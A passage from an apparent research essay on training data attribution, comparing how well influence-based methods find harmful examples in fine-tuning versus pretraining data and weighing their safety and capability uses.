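With the fine-tuning data, a small team could read all 2,780 flagged examples, or remove them and train again to see whether the problem goes away. Nearly three quarters of the flagged examples are harmless, but removing those would do little damage. In the pretraining corpus, a reviewer would have to read about 24,000 flagged documents to find a harmful one. The table probably overstates how well attribution works for pretraining, because the scores are less accurate there than for fine-tuning.

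A developer looking for generally useful text can tolerate noisy attribution scores, because useful documents are common and a few bad choices hardly matter. In pretraining, this favors capability over safety, since noisy scores may be good enough to improve the average document but nearly useless for finding a few dangerous ones. Attribution works much better for fine-tuning data, where the sets are smaller, the training runs are shorter, and developers can feasibly check the results by retraining.

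Safety researchers also have to compare attribution with simpler methods. These do well when harmful data looks harmful, as with unsafe chats or bad medical advice, but they did worse on wrong maths answers and on the ordinary-looking examples that made models easier to attack. Attribution seems to add most when nobody can recognize the harmful data by reading it.

Capability work has no obvious equivalent, because ordinary filters and mixture searches already improve models a good deal without anyone understanding why a document helps. DsDM's sofa advertisement is a possible exception, since a quality filter would probably reject it. But a developer can do without that advertisement if the model can learn the same skill from other text, whereas a safety researcher may have no substitute for finding the cause of a problem.

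### Benefits that are hard to separate

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the human preference judgements used to train reward models are noisy. It describes filtering out the noisy examples with influence functions, using the conjugate gradient method to approximate the inverse Hessian. A more accurate reward model can help a developer train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the assistant better at ordinary tasks.

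Different kinds of attribution research suit different uses. Compressed gradients mostly help auditors, and the optimizer correction by Deng and colleagues helps most in fine-tuning. Models that predict influence scores save the most compute on very large data pools, so they probably help developers choose pretraining data more than they help auditors check a few thousand fine-tuning examples.
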